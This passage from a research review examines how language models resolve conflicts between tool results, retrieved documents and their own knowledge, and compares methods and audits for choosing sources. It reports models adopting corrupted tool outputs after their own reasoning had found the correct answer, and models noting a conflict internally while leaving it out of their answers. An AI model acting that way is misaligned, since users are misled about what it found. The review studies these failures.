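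That excuse does not apply to all the errors. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search, even though the correct answer cannot change over time. The excuse also does not apply to arithmetic. Three of the four GPT models were more than 89% accurate without the tool, but they adopted its false output on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

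Stronger models did only slightly better. Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on a subset of questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, and their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%.

Errors also build up when a task needs several tools. Six models had to look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. They completed over 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both results were corrupted.

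### Reasoning that finds the right answer and drops it

In the arithmetic task, the two Qwen models whose full reasoning Yang and colleagues could read had usually detected the conflict when they gave the user the false number. Among the runs that ended with that number, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%.

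GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so their lower figures are hard to compare. The two GPT models' summaries mentioned a conflict in at most 14.6% of such runs. The models may have missed the conflict, or the summaries may have left it out.

How a result arrives seems to affect whether models accept it. Six models adopted the false numbers 40.2% of the time when they came from a code tool, but only 1.8% of the time when they came in the user's message. Models may have learned to treat the output of a program they ran as settled, although the two conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again. For search results, the source of the message made almost no difference.

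Yang and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt. One told the model to compare results with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and another to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. The table gives accuracy when the tool's results were correct and adoption when they were corrupted:

| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
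|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Telling the model to verify was the only addition that reduced adoption without lowering accuracy on any task. Adoption was still 70% for web search, perhaps because every new search returned the same false answer. A second source without the error might have helped more.

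Further training did little to stop models from adopting false results. Rewarding the model for preferring a response that resisted the false result cut adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and training on examples of successful resistance did not reliably cut it. Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of three open models. A simple classifier using these activations detected corrupted code output with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Pushing the activations in the corresponding direction lowered adoption, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly in two of the three models.

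### Mathematics models that ignore their tools

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems by reasoning in text and running code. In one case, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. Its code correctly returned 17, but its own reasoning had led to 18, and it answered 18.

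Another language model checked more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the solving model's reasoning and its tool's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in over half of these conflicts the solving model kept its own reasoning. For every combination of model and test, the solving model ignored a correct tool output in at least 15% of its errors.

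These figures cover only wrong answers, however, and a model that usually followed its tool could produce similar figures. Suppose that in 100 conflicts the tool is right 90 times and the model's own reasoning is right the other 10, and that the model follows the tool in 80% of conflicts, whichever is right. It will make 18 errors by rejecting a correct tool result and 8 by following a wrong one, so 69% of its errors will come from keeping its own reasoning.

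The errors also had different sources. Yang and colleagues altered the output of code that had run correctly. In the mathematics study, the models ran code they had written, which can compute the wrong thing even when the tool works correctly. Doubting that output is sometimes reasonable, so a high rate of distrust would not in itself be a flaw.

### Whether the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that results like these disagree because researchers have put models in different situations. He tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, with a one-sentence false "document" such as a claim that the wrong person directed a film. In one set-up, the model saw the sentence and then the question. In another, it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation when the sentence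 arrived. A separate test on 100 questions told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer:

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, then question | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| Model has already answered | 84.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
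| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 70.8% |

Once a model had given an answer, it was also more likely to keep it if the subject was well known. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for how well the model knew the fact. When GPT-5.5 hadn't answered first, it followed the document at least 97% of the time, however famous the subject. ClashEval did find an effect of confidence in models that hadn't answered first. Jeripity Venkata may not have seen one because the document made a short, flat assertion and GPT-5.5 accepted it almost every time, leaving little room for differences between subjects.

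The earlier answer had to be a real turn in the conversation. When the prompt included only a description of that answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time.

These results explain part of the disagreement between the tool studies. A search agent often calls its tool before it has settled on an answer, whereas a mathematics model may have reasoned its way to one before its code runs. But the Qwen models in the arithmetic task wrote down the right value and then abandoned it, so stating an answer first does not guarantee that a model will keep it. Running both studies' tasks with the order of reasoning and tool call reversed would test the explanation directly, but nobody has yet done so.

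The five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases they replaced one wrong answer with another, and the percentages are not override rates. The test also used artificial one-sentence documents, which give a model less to judge than a real web page would.

The large effect of conversation order matters to operators designing a reference checker. A model that writes a reference and then sees the search results in the same conversation may be less likely to reject the reference than a fresh copy of the model that receives both together. The fresh copy's judgement is still not independent, but its conversation contains no earlier answer that could bias it.

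### Source labels

Several of these experiments are relevant to operators' common shortcut of labeling a database "authoritative" in the prompt and leaving the model to handle any conflicts between sources.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested whether the source of a claim affects how models answer. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with a short assertion about the answer, worded alike but attributed to either the user or a document. Some questions came with one assertion from each. They then estimated how much the model's own knowledge, the user and the document each changed the odds of a right answer. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and test, the document had more influence than the user. Post-training strengthened this tendency, shifting the Llama models from favouring the user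 to favouring the document.

Attribution mattered much less when the assertion was more natural. A bare statement of the answer had about 85% as much influence when attributed to the user as when attributed to a document. For assertions that used details from the question, the figure was 97% on one test and 99% on the other. Real database records and web pages have plenty of such detail, so source labels may have less effect on them than on bare statements in a test.

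Li and colleagues call most of the 27 models impressionable, meaning that they accepted a correct assertion more than half the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer less than half the time when the assertion was wrong. After fine-tuning on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting assertions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 67% of its correct answers, up from 18%, but its acceptance of helpful corrections fell from 92% to 65%.

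Fine-tuning made that model better at telling good assertions from bad ones, not just more stubborn. The two percentages would add up to about 100 for a model that accepted right and wrong assertions at the same rate. They added up to 110 before the fine-tuning and 132 afterwards. The models in this study were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all old by current standards, and the assertions were synthetic.

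In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared how recency and signs of reliability affect which source a model follows. They generated an artificial risk score that rose or fell over time, then gave the model a written summary and a series of numbers that supported opposite predictions for the next step. In some cases, timestamps showed that one account was more recent. In others, the summary carried a note that its observations were incomplete or corrupted, or half of the numbers were missing. Models followed the more recent account more consistently than they avoided the damaged one.

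Some of this is sensible, because the latest reading is usually the best guide to the next one, and a series with half its numbers missing can still show a clear trend. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and none of the cues explicitly labeled a source as authoritative.

A more direct test of labels comes from Yang and colleagues, who attached them to the corrupted search results and told six models to take them into account:

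| Label on the false result | Mean adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

Changing the reliability label from high to low reduced adoption of the corrupted answer by only 4.6 points. Models adopted answers labelled as coming from Reuters barely more often than those labelled as coming from Reddit. The corrupted answer filled the search results in these tests, so it had no competing answer from a differently labelled source. Labels might matter more when two differently labelled sources disagree.

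The order of sources in a prompt can counteract their labels. In the study by Carletti and colleagues, models generally gave more weight to whichever account came last. Calling a Crossref record authoritative may therefore have less effect when a recent web page follows it, so operators should test both orders.

### Instructions about which source to follow

The last two rows of the table for the five models suggest that an instruction can have a much larger effect than a label. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of less extreme instructions. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, and gave 15 systems one of two instructions. The strict one told the model to use the documents "as the primary source of truth" and answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents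 conflict with well-known facts".

With the strict instruction, models replaced a larger share of their correct answers with the false one. The average increase was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions. For seven large commercial models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share rose from about 10% to 22%. For four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, it rose from 38% to 48%, so they often followed false documents even when the prompt allowed them to disagree.

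The commercial models' 22% is far below the override rates in Yang and colleagues' search test. This may be because Zhou and colleagues altered only one statement, leaving other passages that could still support the right answer, whereas Yang and colleagues rewrote the search results wherever the answer appeared.

The strict instruction did not noticeably help on TriviaQA even when the documents were right. With unaltered passages, average accuracy differed by at most half a point between the two instructions in each group of systems. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, on 500 questions with two open models of 8 billion parameters, the strict instruction increased harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 points. The data did not establish that it also led to more corrections of wrong answers.

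Trivia questions favour the soft instruction because models know many of the answers. Few articles are well known, however, and a model that invented a reference has no sound knowledge of it to prefer over the registry's record. A strict instruction to follow the record when it contradicts the reference could therefore help more with literature references than it did on TriviaQA. It would still be a fixed ranking, so it would have the weakness that Pham Van and Tran identified and help only where the record is usually right.

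Labels and instructions have not been tested on the conflict in the running example, where a Crossref search finds nothing. In all these experiments, the source contradicted the model with a definite answer. An empty search gives the model no other answer to adopt, and calling Crossref authoritative gives it no information about how many real articles are missing from the database.

### Choosing a side without telling the user

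A wrong choice does less harm if the user learns that the sources disagreed. In Yang and colleagues' search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that contained the false content included a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5%. In the search runs where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answer contained the false content, 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers did.

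These agents mostly had to disclose a conflict between a tool and their own knowledge. Disagreements between documents should be easier to report, since both sides are in the prompt. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and real web pages that disagreed about them. Their method splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each claim with each document. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. A claim that describes both views should not count as conflicting, because documents on either side support part of it.

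For GPT-5.4 Mini, 51.3% of claims were conflicting in this sense. Two prompts that asked for more balance reduced this only to 50.4% and 50.2%. Results for GPT-5.4 Nano were similar. For Qwen3-32B, the stronger of the two prompts raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. These percentages depend on a model's reading of the documents, and they count a contradiction over a minor detail as much as one over the main point, so they do not measure how many answers would mislead a reader.

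In some models, the choice of source and the decision to mention a conflict may be separate. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with incompatible answers and asked it to describe any disagreement before answering. It described the disagreement in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, and it left the question open instead of leaning towards one document in only 22.4%. Assefa and Cho could use the model's internal state around the answer to predict almost perfectly which document it would follow. The signal for whether it would mention the conflict was weaker and appeared in a later layer.

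Among 109 answers that had ignored the request to report a conflict, the strongest intervention on that internal signal made the model acknowledge the disagreement in 46. The full set of tests covers only this very small model, with a partial repetition on Gemma 3 1B. Larger models may follow such a request much more often.

The prompts in *RAG-Stress* required a single short answer, as many automated pipelines do, so a model that detected the false statement had no way to report it. Operators who want conflicts reported need an output format that allows it.

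The operator can run a separate check for disagreements between documents. In tests by Liu and colleagues on 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. A registry search doesn't need a model, because the software that sends the query also receives the reply. It can print "no record found in Crossref" beside the reference, whatever the model writes.

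## Tests of methods for choosing between conflicting answers

A model left to weigh sources itself often follows a false document, so researchers have built methods that make the choice explicitly. Of the five designs below, two choose among answers the model has already written, one changes how the model writes its answer, one weighs the documents before the model writes anything, and one decides whether to accept a classifier's prediction. Most of the tests involve conflicts between a model's memory and documents, or between documents. None of the designs gives registry records a separate role.

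### Scoring two finished answers

In *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers the same question twice, once from memory and once after reading 20 passages from Wikipedia. The method then measures the probability the model assigns to each answer under three prompts: the question alone, the question with the passages, and the passages alone. It uses the average log probability per token so that long answers are not penalized for their length.

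Suppose the question is when an article appeared. The model's memory gives 2021 and the documents give 2019. These invented scores are closer to zero for likelier answers:

| Answer | Question only | Question and passages | Passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (memory) | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| 2019 (documents) | −2.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

The prior margin is the difference between the two answers' scores when the prompt contains only the question. Here it is −2.4 − (−0.6) = −1.8, so 2021 is clearly the model's preferred answer from memory.

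The binding margin compares how much each answer's score rises when the question is added to the passages. The score for 2019 rises by 1.6 and the score for 2021 by 0.4, so the margin is 1.2. This discounts an answer that is likely only because the passages mention it often. If the page mentioned 2019 many times, the passages alone might give it a score of −0.5. Adding the question would then raise that score by only 0.2, and the binding margin would be −0.2.

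total = prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin

The system prints the documents' answer if the total is above −1.5 and the direct answer otherwise. In the example, the total is −1.2, so it prints 2019. With the page full of 2019s, the total is −1.9, so it prints 2021. A threshold below zero makes sense because the direct answer usually has the advantage under the prompt that produced it.

The tests used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The largest model's answers exactly matched the reference on 29.3% of questions when it answered from memory and 28.8% when it used documents. Using TrustMargin to choose between the two answers raised the score to 34.4%, and always choosing correctly would have raised it to 40.4%. For the smaller models, TrustMargin scored 2.3 and 3.0 points higher than the better single source. Removing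 the prior margin lowered the largest model's score by 2.9 points, and removing the binding margin lowered it by about 2.

TrustMargin's choice is weak evidence of which answer is better, though. Using the largest model's scores, TrustMargin chose the documents' answer in 76.4% of the cases where that answer was better, but also in 40.0% of the cases where the direct answer was better. A choice of the documents' answer therefore multiplies the odds that it is better by only 1.9.

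On about 60% of the questions, neither answer matched the reference. Some of these answers may have been correct but worded differently, but TrustMargin always outputs one of the two, so it cannot withhold an answer when both are wrong. Xu and colleagues also replaced some of the passages with random ones and found that TrustMargin chose the documents' answer less often when many passages had been replaced. A random passage is easier to reject than a plausible false one, so this result gives little indication of how TrustMargin would handle pages that list fabricated articles.

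### Amplifying the documents

AdaCAD, published in 2025, intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing each token. It adjusts the model's scores, which are log probabilities up to a constant:

new score = score with documents + α × (score with documents − score without documents)

An older method, CAD, keeps α at a fixed value, such as 1. AdaCAD sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

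Suppose the answer can only be 2019 or 2021. From memory, the model gives 90% to 2021. After reading the page, it gives 52% to 2021 and 48% to 2019, so it would still answer 2021. The divergence is about 0.09, and the adjustment raises 2019 to 53%, which changes the answer. CAD would raise 2019 to 88%. Both methods give the page extra influence whether or not it is right.

Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, CAD and eleven other methods on GRACE, a benchmark they built from questions about Wikidata, an open database of facts. Each of the 675 questions in these tests comes with four versions of the context:

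- The clean version contains the original facts.
- The broken version lacks a fact on the path to the answer, so it gives no answer.
- The wrong-branch version gives a wrong answer in place of the right one.
- The competing version contains both the right answer and the wrong one.

The question stays the same, so any difference in a method's results comes from the context. The score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so a system that withheld every answer would score 0. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B. The plain reader is the model with a single prompt, with the instruction that neither the context nor its own knowledge is automatically authoritative.

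| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| FaithfulRAG (follows the context) | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 | 37.2 | 14.2 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Astute RAG (starts from memory) | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| GenRead (ignores the context) | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

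None of the thirteen methods did well on both clean and wrong contexts. Nine of them were also tested on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and showed the same pattern. The methods that follow the context scored between 67 and 71 on clean contexts and between −61 and −74 on wrong ones.

AdaCAD had the best score on clean contexts and one of the worst on wrong ones. The cause is clearest on 267 questions that Llama answered correctly without any context. When the context was wrong, the results were:

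| Result | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| Answer withheld | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right answer | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

Without AdaCAD, the reader model usually detected a problem and gave no answer. AdaCAD turned most of those refusals into wrong answers and recovered almost none of the model's knowledge.

AdaCAD can still be a good choice if the documents are reliable enough. In a mixture of right and wrong contexts, its GRACE scores are higher than the plain reader's when more than about 79% of the contexts are right. The threshold is about 77% based on the scores Pham Van and Tran report on ClashEval, the benchmark of altered documents from the previous section.

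They also measured whether α shows which source is right. It was somewhat higher for wrong contexts (0.335) than for clean ones (0.284). But within wrong contexts, it averaged 0.345 when the model knew the answer and 0.343 when the model's own answer was wrong. AdaCAD therefore favored a false document about as strongly when the model knew the right answer as when it didn't.

This supports their argument that the size of a disagreement cannot show which source is right, but it doesn't test their proof directly, because the context was wrong in both groups. A direct test would compare conflicts in which the context is right with conflicts in which the model's memory is right. AdaCAD's accuracy fell sharply as α at the first token rose, but not as the average α over all tokens rose.

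### Estimating each source separately

Pham Van and Tran then built a system that gathers evidence about the model's memory and takes an estimate of how often the context is right. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the context and writes short notes of what it knows, such as "Dawkins, doctoral adviser, Tinbergen". It does this six times, and the system counts how many runs produce each note.
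2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the context and the notes together. It reports what the context says, what its own knowledge supports, whether they conflict, and its conclusion.
4. A trained classifier, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. It adjusts the answers from the context for the operator's estimate of how often contexts are right, and prints the best candidate if its probability exceeds 50%.

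The formula behind the phrases in the second step takes into account a note's usefulness as well as its probability of being true. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true therefore gets the wording for 67%, while a marginal note with the same chance gets the wording for 20%.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen. The best competing method, which samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent one, scored 29.4. With Llama, the system scored 35.0 and the plain reader scored 27.5. The gain came mainly from wrong contexts, where Qwen's score rose from −63.9 with the plain reader to 17.9 with the system. On clean contexts, Qwen's score fell from 70.5 to 64.3.

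Pham Van and Tran also varied the share of correct contexts and gave the system the true share each time. With Qwen, the system's lead over the best rival was 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were correct, 21 points at half and 11 at three quarters. At 99%, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. With Llama, the leads were smaller and were statistically clear only when at most half of the contexts were correct. An operator would have to estimate the share, but a rough estimate may be enough, since Qwen scored between 43.4 and 45.3 on the full benchmark with the share set anywhere from 10% to 50%.

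The notes contributed more than any other part. Without them, Qwen's score fell to 23.6, almost the same as the plain reader's 22.6, even with the selector and its adjustment. Removing the selector lowered the score by 9.7 points. The notes' effect resembles Jeripity Venkata's result that models stick more firmly to answers they have already given. An operator could therefore try asking for notes before building anything more elaborate.

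The system also warned users more often. With Qwen, it reported a conflict for 76.9% of wrong contexts and 12.7% of clean ones, so a warning makes the odds that the context is wrong about six times higher. Wrong contexts led to a wrong answer without a warning 11.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the plain reader. But when all six runs gave the same wrong name for Dawkins's adviser, no internal signal revealed the mistake.

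GRACE may overstate these benefits because many of its false facts are easy to spot. One context names Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. George Washington is the wrong answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, although removing those questions hardly changed the scores. Pham Van and Tran also developed the system on the same questions used for these results, though they did not train its components on them.

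### Where that system failed

The researchers froze the system and recorded their hypotheses before testing it on two other datasets, ClashEval and a set of questions about housing law. In ClashEval, 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Llama, the system and both comparison methods scored below 0, the score for withholding every answer. The system scored −29.1, better than the plain reader's −40.2 but much worse than the −9.5 of GenRead, which ignored the documents and withheld 62% of its answers.

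The selector should have withheld more answers, but it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting the prior to the true share of unaltered documents reduced its calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The selector had learned from Wikidata facts, but these documents were prose, so the two settings differed in much more than the share of correct contexts. With Qwen, the system did better, at −22.5, but only tied with Astute RAG.

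Qwen answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions on housing law incorrectly from memory. The system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader and 18.7 for the two best methods. Raising the prior to 99% increased the system's score to 8.8. If a model has little knowledge of a subject, notes of that knowledge add mostly errors, and it is better to follow the documents or withhold the answer. Outdated knowledge causes similar harm. On GRACE questions about subjects such as companies' chief executives and owners, the Qwen system scored 16 points lower than the plain reader on clean contexts, probably because its memory was out of date.

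An earlier selector failed in a different way on Mintaka, a set of more varied questions. The model's own conclusions scored 44.2, but the selector lowered the score to 26.4 by choosing things mentioned in the notes. For example, it chose "Mississippi River" for a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. A trained selector can therefore discard a correct answer that the model has already found.

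Its training labels also counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so the selector learned to prefer long lists of names. Under stricter scoring, its result on GRACE dropped from 48.9 to 19.2. A reference checker trained on partial title matches could have the same problem.

When some documents were false, even the final version could keep errors rare only by leaving most questions unanswered. On ClashEval with Qwen, if at most 5% of the answers it gave were allowed to be wrong, it could answer 93% of questions when no documents were altered, but only 16% when a tenth were altered. Pham Van and Tran therefore do not claim that the system is reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

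### Turning conflict into uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, address disagreements among retrieved documents. For each of five passages, a small model extracts the answer that the passage supports and scores the strength of the support. If there are M possible answers and a passage gives them scores e₁ to e_M, then

weight on answer j = eⱼ / (e₁ + … + e_M + M)

The remaining weight, M divided by the same total, represents ignorance. For example, if the candidates are 2019 and 2021 and a page scores 8 for 2019 and 0 for 2021, the weight on 2019 is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and the weight on ignorance is 0.2. An irrelevant page scores 0 for both years, so all its weight goes on ignorance.

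The system then combines the passages with a variant of Dempster's rule. As described earlier, the original rule discards the conflict between two sources and scales up whatever remains. EvidentialRAG moves 60% of the conflict into ignorance instead. Let the second passage put 0.75 on 2021 and 0.25 on ignorance. The conflict is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the two rules give:

| Rule | 2019 | 2021 | Ignorance |
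|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| EvidentialRAG | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If ignorance is below 0.35, the system answers normally. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree, as it would in this example. At 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer.

The order of the passages can change the outcome because the system combines them one at a time. Suppose two passages each assign 0.8 to 2019 and a third assigns 0.8 to 2021. If the 2021 passage comes last, ignorance ends at 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. If it comes second, ignorance ends at 0.22 and the system answers 2019. The same three passages should not lead to different actions, so an operator would benefit from trying several orders.

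Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions with ambiguous or contradictory documents from CRAG, a benchmark for systems that search. A language model judged the responses, and people checked a sample of 200 drawn from all the tests. They compared it with three other systems: plain retrieval, Self-RAG, in which the model criticises the passages and its own answer, and Corrective RAG, which looks for better documents when the first ones seem poor:

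| System | Unsupported claim in response | Conflict explained | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Much of the reduction in unsupported claims seems to come from answering less often. Assuming that responses without a definite answer contained no unsupported claims, 57% of EvidentialRAG's definite answers contained them, compared with 60% for Corrective RAG. Withholding more answers can still be the right policy. On a set of multi-step questions with consistent documents, EvidentialRAG gave no answer only 5.2% of the time and was about as accurate as Corrective RAG.

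Moving all the conflict into ignorance reduced the share of responses containing an unsupported claim to 35.2%, from 45.6% with Dempster's original rule in the same system. Moving 60% of it gave practically the same result.

Some of the other figures are puzzling. Raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 made the system withhold fewer answers, as expected, but unsupported claims fell from 34.8% to 32.1%. Lowering them to 0.20 and 0.50 increased both withheld answers and unsupported claims. If high ignorance marks the riskier questions, answering more of them should produce more unsupported claims. The paper also gives an F1 score of 71.5 for refusals, although the precision and recall it reports imply about 70.3.

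EvidentialRAG treats all passages as equally reliable and independent. Like Dempster's original rule, it would therefore not catch a fabricated reference that several pages had copied.

### Deferring on any warning

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, use a much simpler rule. Their classifier reads a clinical note in English, Hindi or Punjabi and assigns it to one of six categories, such as spinal or hip. A separate layer accepts the prediction only if all three of these conditions hold:

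- The classifier's confidence reaches a fixed threshold.
- The symptoms in the note support the category.
- The risk of a language problem is low.

Otherwise, the system defers the case to a person. The rule never replaces the classifier's answer with another, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, which the Mintaka selector did.

The classifier was right on 71.5% of 5,000 held-out notes. The rule accepted 72.3% of the classifier's predictions, and 84.4% of those were right. These figures imply that the rule caught about 60% of the classifier's errors, and that about 62% of the roughly 1,385 predictions it deferred for review were wrong.

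However, almost 16% of the predictions accepted under all three conditions were wrong. The rule falls far short of the 97.5% chance of being right that the running example requires before the system accepts a reference. The confidence score and the evidence check both depend on the same note, so a misleading note could pass both.

Adding conditions would catch more errors but also defer more right answers. If each condition wrongly failed for 5% of right answers, independently of the others, three conditions would defer 14% of right answers and ten would defer 40%. The rule also defers in the same way whether the evidence contradicts the prediction or is merely insufficient, a distinction that matters a great deal for a registry with uneven coverage.

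Ali and colleagues applied the rule to existing records and left a trial with clinicians for later work. The 84.4% is therefore the accuracy of only the predictions that the system accepted, not the combined accuracy of the system and its reviewers.

### What each design requires

The designs ran on different questions, models and scoring methods, so their results don't show which is best. Their requirements are easier to compare:

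| Design | What it needs | Cost | Can it withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMargin | Token probabilities for both answers | 4.6 seconds per question, against 1.0 for the documents' answer alone (8B model) | No |
| AdaCAD | Token probabilities and control over generation | Two passes through the model for every token | Only if the model writes a refusal |
| EvidentialRAG | A second model, and labelled data to set the thresholds | 2.1 seconds, against 1.2 for plain retrieval | Yes, or it can report the conflict |
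| Orthopaedic rule | A trained classifier, a threshold and rules for the two checks | A person reviews 27.7% of cases | Yes, by deferring |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | Labelled data, a base rate and some token probabilities | 5.2 seconds, against 0.07 for the plain reader (Qwen) | Yes |

An operator can't use TrustMargin or AdaCAD if the model does not expose token probabilities. EvidentialRAG would still work, and so would a rule like the orthopaedic one if it used another measure of confidence, such as agreement between samples.

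Only Pham Van and Tran's system takes the base rate as an explicit setting. The other designs use a fixed threshold or weight in every deployment unless the operator retunes it. TrustMargin, for example, used a threshold of −1.5 in all its main tests, which would be too high for a very reliable set of documents and too low for an unreliable one.

### Adding a registry as a third source

GRACE comes close to including an authoritative database because its contexts consist of Wikidata facts. But the methods treat those facts as ordinary context, and Wikidata also supplies the answers that count as right. The benchmark therefore measures errors the researchers inserted, not errors already in Wikidata. The housing-law test uses actual statutes, which are legally authoritative, but the search found the relevant statute for only about 30% of questions. The main difficulty was therefore finding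 the statute, not deciding whether to trust it.

Most of these designs could treat a registry record that contradicts a model's reference as another document. Pham Van and Tran suggest a prior of 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones, so a Crossref record found through a DOI would get a high prior. But their system has only one setting for this prior, so a web page and a registry record in the same context would get the same value, even though the record is usually more reliable.

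These methods are harder to apply to an empty search, as in the running example. TrustMargin would have no second answer to score. EvidentialRAG would count the missing record as ignorance, which is reasonable for a registry with poor coverage but discards strong evidence if the registry should have held the article. The prior in Pham Van and Tran's system adjusts only answers that come from the context, and an empty search supplies none.

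GRACE's broken contexts test how methods handle missing facts, but every question in the benchmark has a right answer, so a missing fact never means that the thing in question doesn't exist. A selector trained on such data could not learn that an empty Crossref search makes it more likely that an article is fabricated. To learn that, it would need labelled examples of real and fabricated references with their search results, including searches that found nothing.

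## Audits of databases: what a missing or mismatched record shows

Reference checking provides the best evidence on how often a database search finds no record of a work that exists, because researchers have audited many millions of published references.

### How common fabricated references are

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference, the software looked up the attached identifier in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and Crossref, and compared the record with the reference. After filtering out harmless mismatches, it searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. A mismatched reference counted as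 fabricated if none of the four databases had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

An audit of 97.1 million references classified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The figure of 4,046 appears in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), from the lead author's university, and in the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, from a co-author's university. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped by mistake.

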